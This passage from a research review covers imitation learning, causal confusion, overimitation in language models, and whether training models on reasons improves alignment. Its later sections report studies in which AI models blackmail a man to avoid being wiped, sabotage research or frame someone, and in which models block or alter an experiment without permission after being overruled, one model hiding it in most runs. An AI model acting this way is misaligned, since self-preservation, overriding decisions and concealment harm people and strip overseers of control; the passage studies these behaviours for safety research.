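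*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains the mistake with two probabilities. When the light is on in the recordings, the probability that the driver is braking is close to 1. But if someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual. Cloning estimates the first probability, although driving safely requires the second.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the student's input. In Pong, the student with this extra information predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A model given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one without it, but it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice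 as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset either by letting the student act and scoring the results, or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods add information that the original demonstrations lack. They note that recorded observations alone cannot, in general, reveal causes.

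The car performs a useful step at the wrong time because it has learned the wrong reason for it, whereas overimitation means copying useless steps. Both problems arise because a student can achieve a low loss even if a step is useless or the student performs it for a different reason than the demonstrator did.

Researchers still disagree about how much causal confusion explains. Park and Levine found that robots that could see their recent history fitted the data better but performed worse, even with unlimited demonstrations. Causal confusion could explain this if the robots learned to repeat their last action. But a robot with more inputs also has more ways to end up in an unfamiliar situation, and Park and Levine could not tell which explanation was right.

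*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a related problem in models that predict sequences. An expert's action in a demonstration is evidence about what the expert knew. If the model treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence, it takes an arbitrary choice as a reason to make that choice again. In simulations with several slot machines, such models tended to settle on a machine they had already chosen, often the wrong one.

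### What the demonstrator could see

Sometimes the demonstrator acts on something the student cannot observe. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of learning to drive from drone footage. The drone records positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses to decide whether to accelerate.

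In the simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The driver considers both the traffic and the light, and earns a reward of 1 every time. The footage doesn't show the light, so her choices look like coin tosses whatever the traffic is doing. A student that reproduces her recorded frequencies perfectly also tosses a coin, and earns 0.5 on average. Knowing her reason would not help this student, because no rule that ignores the light does better than 0.5.

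Zhang and colleagues work out when copying is safe, given a diagram of what influences what. Copying works if the student sees everything the expert used and no hidden factor affects the expert's action. If the student sees less, it is guaranteed to match the expert's results only when the variables it sees account for every connection between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. If the tail light influenced the driver but made no difference to the outcome, the student could copy her without seeing it. Even when the diagram offers no guarantee, the particular numbers in the data sometimes make successful imitation possible.

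A model trained only on demonstrations can miss what the demonstrator was responding to, and so can a person learning to cook. Suppose a cook soaks her cassava longer when the raw root tastes bitter. Someone who only counts the nights will see the number vary for no apparent reason, and if they copy the average, they will soak the most poisonous roots for too few nights.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended this work to longer tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. Its compass reading depends partly on wind that the robot cannot observe. In the demonstrations, certain readings go with certain turns, but when the wind changes, a robot that relies on the compass turns into walls. Across the tasks, methods that used every available input almost never succeeded. The new methods, which ignored misleading inputs such as the compass,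 reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

The researchers supplied the causal diagram, so the robots did not discover what to ignore on their own. The new methods also let the robots practise in the maze, which goes beyond learning from demonstrations. Plain cloning with the right inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% in a humanoid robot's maze that took more than a thousand steps to cross. Even when a student attends to the right things, small errors can take it off the expert's path and into situations no demonstration covers.

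### Answers without the working

Language models raise a version of this problem when the student sees the teacher's answers but not its reasoning. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, call this distillation without rationale and define it formally. The teacher receives an input *X*, goes through some reasoning *R* and produces an answer *Y*. The probability of each answer is a sum over the possible lines of reasoning:

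*p*(*y* given *x*) = sum over *r* of *p*(*y* given *r*, *x*) × *p*(*r* given *x*)

The student trains on pairs (*x*, *y*) of input and answer instead of triples (*x*, *r*, *y*) that also include the reasoning. The pairs leave out information whenever the input and answer don't determine the reasoning. For example, a teacher that sees 2 and 2 and answers 4 may have added or multiplied.

Singh and colleagues expect such a student to inherit the teacher's quirks and systematic errors, and to learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs but fail on longer problems or new combinations. But varied examples can reveal a reason that nobody states. One answer may leave the teacher's method unclear, but if the teacher also sees 3 and 3 and answers 6, it was adding. Singh and colleagues describe their limit on what the student can learn as conceptual, and they accept distillation without rationale for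 simple tasks or where the available reasoning is unreliable.

Their "rationale" is also narrower than the reason for a practice. It means the steps that lead to an answer, and someone can follow every step without knowing why the method is sound.

### Four predictions

The human evidence and the training objective together suggest four predictions about a model that learns from demonstrations without reasons:

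1. It copies useless steps along with useful ones.
2. It goes on performing them when they become costly.
3. It fails in situations where the missing reason would have recommended something else.
4. Supplying the reasons helps most in new situations.

The prediction about useless steps follows almost directly from the worked example, because training penalizes a student for leaving out the tap whether or not the tap does anything. The parallel with children is loose, since children decide step by step what to copy, while the best-fitting student matches how often the teacher performs each step.

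A student trained only on demonstrations learns about penalties only from how the demonstrator responded to them. If the penalty for tapping rose from 1 to 20, the loss on the old demonstrations would be the same, so training on them would not teach the student to tap less. But if the teacher had tapped ordinary boxes and never fragile ones, the student could learn to avoid tapping fragile boxes without learning why. The prediction therefore applies to penalties that never varied in the training data. Children are a poor guide here because they kept performing useless steps while losing a race to a puppet, but performed them less when the step destroyed something the experimenter valued.

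Learners who copy a practice without knowing its reason can repeat a step when it isn't needed or drop it when it is. A student that has learned "tap every box" will tap a box even when its lid is already loose. European farmers ate maize without lime because their mills had removed the visible reason for adding it, but they still needed the niacin that lime makes available. To test whether missing reasons cause such errors, a researcher has to know the real reason for a step and find a case where acting on that reason would mean departing from the habit.

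A stated reason adds little when the demonstrations already show what to do. It should help more when two rules fit the demonstrations but lead to different actions in a new case, because the student can use the reason to choose between them. There is little evidence for this from studies of people. In the wheel experiment, written theories did not speed up improvement, which fits the prediction because the task never changed. However, incomplete theories also narrowed what people tried.

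Not every explanation will help a student, either. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a particular student may be unable to use a correct solution. It measures this by revealing part of the solution and checking how often the student can finish it. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) examines teachers that see the correct answer before they write their reasoning. When the researchers secretly replaced that answer with a wrong one, the teacher's reasoning arrived at the wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. Such reasoning justifies an answer instead of finding it, much as the villagers' talk of bald babies may justify an existing taboo. A student that learns from it may learn to work backwards from an answer it won't have when solving problems itself.

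### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Children use causal knowledge and social motives when they copy an adult opening the puzzle box, but a model's training objective includes neither. A child leaves out an action that the adult follows with "Oops". An accident counts in the training loss like any other action, so if 10% of the demonstrations contain the same slip, the model that fits them best will make it 10% of the time. A model should therefore copy more accidents than a child does. It also has no wish to please the demonstrator, so if a model and a child both tap the lid, that isn't evidence that they do it for the same reason.

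Food traditions also differ from what a model copies because people had many generations to drop recipes that made them ill. A single training run has no such filter, so the argument that old practices deserve some trust does not apply to what a model has copied.

Developers often filter demonstrations before training a model on them. *HEAL* describes keeping only the examples of a teacher's reasoning that pass a quality check. If the check covers only whether the final answer is right, it removes failed attempts but keeps any useless steps in the successful ones, just as people who copy the best hunter copy his song along with his arrows.

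The most important difference may be what a language model has learned before it sees the demonstrations. Developers first train it on a vast amount of general text, a stage called pretraining, and in that text people often explain why they do things. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that language models can, in a narrow sense, predict how a person's observations and internal states relate to what the person does or says. A model trained on text about stuck lids might infer why the teacher taps them, even if no demonstration mentions the reason.

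The two tapping rules would still fit the demonstrations equally well, but the model would now start out biased toward one of them. If pretraining does supply reasons in this way, the predictions should hold best for practices whose purpose is rarely written about or differs from what most people would assume. Common practices would be a poor test, because a model could get them right without learning anything about reasons from the demonstrations.

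### When copying helps a learner understand

Close copying also has advantages that the predictions leave out. Park and Levine found that their robots often kept improving after they had begun, by the usual measure, to fit the training demonstrations too closely. This may be because a robot that sticks to the nearest demonstration rarely strays into situations it has never seen, though Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this.

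Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, go further and suggest that copying can help a learner build its own understanding. Their co-author Claudio Tennie also worked on the ape and bonobo experiments. They simulated learners looking for rewards over twenty rounds in a grid of 100 squares with walls. Some learners could watch an expert for the first ten rounds, but never tried to work out what it wanted or knew. The rest were alone throughout.

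Some of the learners with an expert copied it by moving towards it. Others gave extra value to the moves they had seen it make. In every group, including the solitary learners, half learned only which moves led to reward in which squares. The other half also learned where each move led, and between moves they used this map to rehearse routes.

All the copiers did better than the solitary learners while the expert was present. Once the expert had gone, performance collapsed among the learners that had followed it without a map, and they did worse than solitary learners without a map. Those that had followed it with a map kept improving and ended up doing best. Their maps were closer to the expert's than the solitary learners' maps were, especially near the rewards. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, all the learners with maps recovered.

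Copying had taken these learners to useful parts of the grid, where they then learned from their own experience. Keßler and colleagues suggest that this could make overimitation more worthwhile for humans than for chimpanzees, if humans rely more on such maps. This is speculation, since the simulation included neither species and the team has not yet tested the idea on people.

The result is a counterexample to the claim that copying without reasons leaves a learner without understanding. It is a weaker challenge to the four predictions, because every learner also collected its own rewards, even while the expert was there. The learners that followed the expert without a map come closest to behaviour cloning, and they failed as soon as they had nobody to follow. The expert also had no useless habits to pass on, so the simulation could not show whether learners with a map would copy a pointless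 detour on the way to each reward, or how soon they would drop it.

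## Tests of unnecessary copying in language models

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that language models imitate, and described them as a technology for passing on what people already know. They argued that children can also innovate, by finding new uses for everyday tools and working out unfamiliar causes.

That contrast no longer describes AI in general. It concerned models that had learned mainly from text and images made by people. Developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a program checks the answers, so a model can find methods that no demonstration contained. Yiu and colleagues allowed for this by putting "(yet)" in their title. It is still unclear how much a model picks up when it has only examples to learn from, and whether it can tell the useful parts of an example from the rest.

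### Learning a group's rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested unnecessary copying in groups of three language models that discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of the models, both copies of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, already followed a rule, such as putting a lightning-bolt emoji in every message. The third, Google's Gemma-3 4B, was a newcomer whose instructions didn't mention the rule. If its last message broke the rule, the others replied only "No response." If it complied, they shared their answers and reasoning, which improved its score. Each run had 50 questions, each discussed for three rounds. The newcomer mostly watched at first and mostly took part later.

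The 48 rules served only to admit or exclude. Wynn and colleagues adapted 38 of them from a test of how well models follow instructions. A message might have to stay under 30 words, use the word "true" exactly twice or begin with "Great question!". The other ten used invented words. For example, a message might have to open with "gramblix" or replace every "and" with "drendal". A model has seen plenty of emojis in training, but it could not have learned there that this particular group requires one.

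A record of the last ten debates did not help the newcomer much. It rarely followed the rule, even in a version that ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a module, a second model that edits the newcomer's draft before the group sees it. They tried four designs:

- In Direct Edit, the second model reads past conversations and makes the draft consistent with them.
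- In Infer + Edit, it first states the rule in a sentence or two and then applies it.
- In Contrastive, it compares the group's own messages with newcomer messages that the group refused to answer.
- In Theory of Mind, it guesses what each member believes the rule to be and revises its guesses after every debate.

Direct Edit worked best, with about 61% of messages following the rule. The choice of model inside the module mattered as much as the design. Averaged over the designs, Google's Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5-nano. Compliance was 61% for rules that only required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase, and 17% for rules about exact counts.

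Some failures had little to do with understanding the rule. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B opened with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time under a rule that was identical except for the word.

### Habits that nobody enforced

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual group members meaningless habits from the same list. In one run the rule was to use the lightning bolt, but members also used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The group never refused to answer a newcomer for leaving these out. Wynn and colleagues counted it as overimitation if the newcomer copied any of these habits.

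Agents that followed the rule better also copied more of the habits. In the lightning-bolt run, the Theory of Mind module identified the bolt but required all four items. It also assigned them functions, such as using the star to mark secondary points in lists. Modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat less, but copying still rose as a module's description of the rule became more accurate.

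Many agents copied habits more often than they followed the rule, but the comparison is uneven because showing any one of several habits counted as copying. An agent that independently reproduces each mannerism it sees half the time would follow the single rule 50% of the time and show at least one of three habits 87.5% of the time, without favouring the habits. "Side" is also an ordinary word that can appear by coincidence.

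Direct Edit's results are weak evidence about whether a model can tell a rule from a habit. The second model is instructed to make the draft "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", and the star and "velmish" are such patterns. A child would also perform the useless steps if an adult told them to copy a demonstration exactly.

Even the other designs probably do not show overimitation in the strict sense. Nothing here corresponds to the transparent wall of the puzzle box. The rule is as pointless in itself as the habits, so an agent can tell them apart only by noticing who does what and when the group refuses to answer. The Theory of Mind module received the members' messages without names, which made it harder to detect that a habit belonged to one member. It could still have detected that some members' messages lacked the star.

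The agents' behaviour is also sensible by the earlier rule for when copying is worthwhile. Adding a star takes almost no effort, and a newcomer who is refused loses a round of help. An agent could leave out the star once to see whether the group still answers, but it has little reason to while copying is this easy.

### A price on copying

To make copying take up more words, Wynn and colleagues replaced the members' small habits with long ones, such as opening a message with a Shakespearean sonnet or with a sentence for every letter of the alphabet. The newcomer was limited to 200 words per message, and a sonnet would use about half of them. Both the newcomer and the module were told about the limit in their instructions.

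Rule-following and accuracy both fell steeply in nearly every version. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model used inside the modules, both fell by more than half under every design. They fell especially far for the agents that had copied most in the earlier test. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents kept copying and ran out of room for the rule and the answer.

This is plausible, but they infer the copying from the falls and don't report how often it happened. The habits also changed along with the effort they required, so no agent faced the same habit at two levels of effort. A module might have missed a lightning bolt among the sonnets without copying a sonnet itself. One of the demanding habits, setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps, may also help a model with a hard question.

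Wynn and colleagues contrast the agents with children, who they say copy selectively and copy less when copying has a downside. They cite the 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues, but in that experiment the useless action harmed someone else. A word limit is more like the race against a puppet, in which children kept performing useless steps to their own disadvantage, so by that comparison the agents resemble children. A better test of the contrast would use the same habit with and without a penalty, count the copying directly, and include a habit that harms someone else.

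The newcomer and two of the three models inside the modules were small, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

Models can also copy too much from worked examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that read a solved puzzle about the digits 1 to 8 before attempting another. The solution split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The new puzzle was about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each sum to 18. The paper treats this as a misapplied step.

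The conclusion that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each sum to 18 is still true if the new number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once. Those digits sum to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even because 36 is even, and it can't be 22 because four digits would then have to sum to 7, when the smallest possible sum is 10. The difference is therefore 0. The model copied a correct statement without the argument that makes it correct here, and it overlooked the separate requirement that the last digit be even.

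In all these cases the model copied from text in its context, without any change to its weights. The four predictions in the previous section are about distillation, which does change the weights.

### Students that write as much as their teacher

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether student models learn when to reason at length or only learn to write long traces. The title's first idiom refers to someone who tries to copy how people in Handan walk, fails, and forgets how he used to walk.

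The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. Earlier research had found that such models write longer traces on problems that take people longer to solve. Hu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its traces and with six ordinary chat models from the same families. The problems ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to everyday judgements about causes. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of its trace length with the logarithm of the time people took.

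The mean correlation was 0.64 for the teacher and 0.34 for the students. For the chat models, which stand in for the students before distillation, it was 0.53, significantly higher than for the students (P = 0.011). The students wrote about as much as the teacher on average, but they distributed the length differently across problems. Their pattern matched the teacher's slightly less well than the chat models' did (0.32 against 0.39), but not significantly so.

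Hu and colleagues attribute this to how the two kinds of training assign credit. Reinforcement learning rewards a long trace only if it ends in a correct answer. Training a student to copy traces gives filler and crucial steps equal weight, so the student can learn what long reasoning looks like without learning when a problem needs it. This fits the prediction that students copy useless steps along with useful ones, though Hu and colleagues did not identify which steps were useless.

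The students were also more accurate than the chat models, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7%, so whatever they lost did not make them worse at the problems overall. The comparison is imperfect because the chat models had their own training in following instructions, and most were not the models the students started from. Hu and colleagues also counted a chat model's whole response but only the reasoning part of a student's.

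The "Linear Inflation Law" is harder to accept. It holds that students write about 2.44 times as much as before, however difficult the problem. If that were exactly true, the students' correlation with human times would have stayed at 0.53, because multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which doesn't change the correlation. The figure of 2.44 comes from each model's average length divided by its accuracy, so it cannot show what happened on easy and hard problems separately.

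In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), output length did not grow by a fixed multiplier either. The student model's average output rose from 684 to 3,972 tokens on the easiest of four sets of maths problems, about 6 times as much, and from 825 to 15,902 on the hardest, about 19 times as much. The student wrote more when the problems were harder, but these averages do not show that it matches human effort from problem to problem.

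Researchers also disagree about whether the length of a trace measures effort. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) criticises work that treats the two as equivalent. If the criticism is right, the lower correlation shows that the students' traces changed, but not that the students lost an ability to judge difficulty.

### A chemistry student that stopped reconsidering

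A student model can also learn to leave out a step because its teacher did. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. A larger model, Kimi K3, wrote explanations for 40,000 reactions, and the student trained on them.

Aneesh and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", which they call backtracking.

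| Source of the traces | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Student after training on them | 0.27 | 12.6% |

The student then trained on its own outputs in two further stages, which raised the rate only to 0.33. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% with the teacher's explanations and to 42.8% by the end.

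Kimi K3 may have rarely backtracked for a good reason, which is that it could see the correct product while it wrote. The student has to find the product itself. If so, the student learned a way of working without the condition that made it suitable, and its training included nothing about this difference. But Aneesh and colleagues had also asked the teacher for concise explanations under fixed headings, which could also have reduced backtracking, and they did not separate the two causes. Anthropic's experiments, in the next section, examine what happens when training does include reasons.

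They also caution that their measure counts phrases from a fixed list, and that nobody has yet checked it against human judgements of when a trace really reconsiders something. They add that they trained each version of the student once and analysed only the small student's reasoning.

When Aneesh and colleagues asked the student to consider alternatives, it produced more of the phrases, with backtracking rising from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy did not change significantly. When they told the student that its answer was wrong, regardless of whether it was, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and corrected only 6% of its wrong ones. After a neutral request to review its answer, it abandoned about 6% of its correct answers.

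Aneesh and colleagues hypothesize that the student never learned when and how to revise because the explanations rarely showed it. The original model backtracked constantly and was almost always wrong about the chemistry, so the student did not lose a habit that had been working. The original model also had too few correct answers to compare how readily it and the student would give them up.

The same explanations had a very different effect on a stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, whose accuracy rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, above the 57.4% that Kimi K3 scored without seeing the products. Before training, fewer than half of its attempts reached an answer within the token limit. Afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens, so the concise style probably helped it, though it may have limited the smaller student.

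A student can therefore outperform the model it copies, but the scores here reflect more than reasoning ability. Many of the questions omit a chemical that the reaction needs, and Kimi K3 then tends to answer that no reaction occurs. The student had trained on the recorded products and had learned that a reaction usually does occur. On reduction reactions, where almost every question omitted a needed chemical, the student scored 67.0% and the teacher scored 2.6%.

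### Training on damaged traces

If a student model copies everything in a trace, researchers can find out which parts help by damaging some parts before training. Li and colleagues did this with 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems, written by the model QwQ. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version and tested each copy on four sets of maths problems.

| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
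|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| "Wait" and similar phrases removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of each step. The losses in the last three rows are large and appear on all four tests. Removing the hesitant phrases lowered scores only slightly, so the phrases apparently contributed little. The loss from wrong final answers is even less certain than it looks, because most of it comes from three problems on a 30-problem test.

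The results for random digits do not show that content is unimportant, because the correct digit is still the most common one when 70% of the digits are random. If each random digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the correct digit appears 37% of the time (the 30% left unchanged, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student model that matches these frequencies still gives the correct digit the highest probability. When all the digits are random, every digit appears 10% of the time, so the correct one is no more common than the others. That could explain why accuracy barely falls at 70% and collapses at 100%. The student had also learned a lot of arithmetic before this training, which would help it tolerate errors.

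The copies trained on shuffled steps are the clearest case of a model performing a step without its reason. More than 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Shuffling had moved such words to the start of many training traces, and the copies put them there too. They also referred to earlier calculations that they had never made.

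Experiments with mazes suggest instead that a trace can help even when it has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a trace of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze, followed by the path it found. A program could check every step of such a trace, which is rarely possible with reasoning in ordinary language.

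Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the records between mazes, so that each path followed a record from a different maze. Models trained on the swapped records did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record followed by a correct path. The length of the records was only weakly related to how much searching a maze required.

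These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that inserting steps from other problems does damage. But a swapped maze record still describes one coherent search, whereas an inserted step interrupts a solution and may contradict the steps around it. Coherence within a trace may therefore matter more than whether the trace fits the problem. The student models also differed greatly, since one was large and could already do mathematics, while the others were small and trained only on mazes. These experiments don't show which difference explains the conflicting results.

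Because a language model computes each new token separately, *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests viewing such traces as a way to carry information from one computation to the next. That information need not match what the words mean to a human reader. This could explain how an invalid trace can precede a correct path, though the maze results do not establish it. Writing any long trace might also help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers.

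How useful a step in a reasoning trace looks to a reader may not reflect how much it helps the student model. To establish that a step is irrelevant, a researcher has to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results.

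## Whether teaching the reasons changes what a model learns

Developers can put reasons directly into the training examples by having the assistant explain to the user why it is doing one thing rather than another. According to the fourth prediction, such explanations should help most when the model later meets a situation unlike the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test of this idea, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

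### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

The test consists of three fictional dilemmas in which misconduct would help the model reach a goal. In one, the model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or threaten to expose him. The other two dilemmas offer chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

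Kutasov and colleagues began with plain demonstrations. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, collected responses to them, and kept about 10,000 in which the model declined to do wrong. These examples closely resembled the test, but training on them lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then collected new responses with extra instructions in the prompt. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instructions and trained the student only on the responses, which more often included reasoning about the model's values. This lowered the rate to about 3%.

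In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their approvals. Claude drafted these responses when instructed to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote each response.

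| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals with more reasoning about values (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More refusals of that kind (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, even though the model only talks to a user in the advice data and has to use tools and act for itself in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct.

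Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the prediction that a model trained on demonstrations fails in situations they don't cover, although the two models also differ in other ways.

### What else the better responses changed

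Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the responses that produced the drop from 15% to 3% differed in more than their reasons. They print one response of each kind. Even in the plain one, the model gives a reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system, saying that doing so would compromise its integrity and might have unpredictable effects. The better response discusses the model's obligations at greater length, but in it the model also plans to object openly to the unfair way people are comparing it with another system and to raise the problem through proper channels. The student could have learned from that conduct as well as from the reasons.

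According to the technical account, the researchers sampled new responses, although Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the change as rewriting the responses to include deliberation. Rewriting would have been a cleaner experiment, because the researchers could have left each action as it was. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples was not responsible. The length and tone of the responses could still matter.

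The 19% figure also casts some doubt on the conclusion. Advice usually comes with reasons, and Claude wrote the original advice under instructions to follow the constitution, so those responses probably contained plenty of explanation. They still helped very little. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons or improved the judgement in the advice. Either way, the result is stronger evidence for the effect of response quality than for the effect of including reasons.

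The researchers also lowered misconduct without adding any reasons, by placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training. The same responses reduced misconduct less without the instruction. The student apparently learns something from seeing good conduct despite a prompt that encourages the opposite.

Research outside AI safety comes closer to changing only the explanations. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained to rate conversations with and without explanations of the ratings. On datasets the models had not trained on, explanations improved their judgments of naturalness in every case but one. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) held back one language task at a time and trained models on the rest. Models trained on rationales did better on the unseen task than models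 trained on answers alone, and the benefit was larger for small models. Both results support the prediction about new situations. But explanations also make the training text longer, and the maze experiments showed that extra text can help a model even when it describes the wrong maze.

In Anthropic's experiments with refusals and advice, "reasoning" means the explanation the user can see. The researchers switched off Claude's private reasoning trace in all of these datasets, so the experiments don't show how training on private traces full of good reasons would affect a model. They also don't show whether the visible explanation leads to the choice or merely accompanies it.

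Anthropic was also testing its own model with data that its own models had written. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but adds that its methods cannot rule out serious misconduct in other situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), some of them from Anthropic, looked for such situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory objects to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent, and the project leader overrules the objection.

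Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce unwanted behavior, partly by trying them on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. But they show that a perfect score on the old test does not guarantee one on every new test. The Claude models also seem to have acted for an ethical reason, so a model can act on reasons and still do something its developer does not want.

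### The same demonstrations after different explanations

The advice experiment doesn't show whether a reason can determine which of two rules a student learns when the demonstrations fit both, as when a teacher taps lids that are all stuck. Testing that requires identical demonstrations with different explanations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. (This is not the Li whose team damaged reasoning traces.) Kutasov was one of the project's supervisors, so the study is not independent of Anthropic's work.

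A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. In model spec midtraining, the model first learns from general text as usual. It then trains on synthetic memos, blog posts and reports that discuss the spec and its reasons, before training on demonstrations.

Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents attributing these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents attributing them to a liking for American things. After the chat training, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

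The cheese chats fitted both values, so the difference must have come from what the models had read. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the effect appeared only when the documents stated that the behaviour followed from the value, not when the two merely occurred together.

An independent team has since repeated the test on a much larger model. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which the model sends ships on trading runs. Some copies of the model read about dispatchers who follow a Charter, a set of rules based on egalitarian principles. Others read about dispatchers who follow Coin, a policy of maximising profit. Each copy read 190 million tokens about its own policy. All of them then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which both policies favoured the same crew.

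The researchers then tested cases where the two policies favored different crews. The model that had read about the Charter chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. Because the world and its rules are fictional, the models could not have learned a preference for either policy in earlier training. This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can determine how a model extends ambiguous demonstrations to new cases.

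The Charter model also kept choosing the Charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. In its demonstrations, following the Charter had never meant giving up profit, so it had no examples of when to stop following it. This fits the second prediction. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the developer wants the model to follow the Charter at any price.

The explanations worked less well for rules that the demonstrations left out. In another experiment, the documents described all seven of the Charter's rules, but the demonstrations covered only five. The model GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy not trained on documents about the Charter. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

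The documents also included stories of dispatchers obeying the two rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced those stories with an equal amount of general description, that gain shrank in both models. Some of what looks like learning from reasons is therefore learning from demonstrations written as stories.

### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on dilemmas in which an AI agent learns that its company may replace it. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgement. The demonstrations were ordinary one-question conversations. The table gives the average misconduct rate for two versions of the Qwen model.

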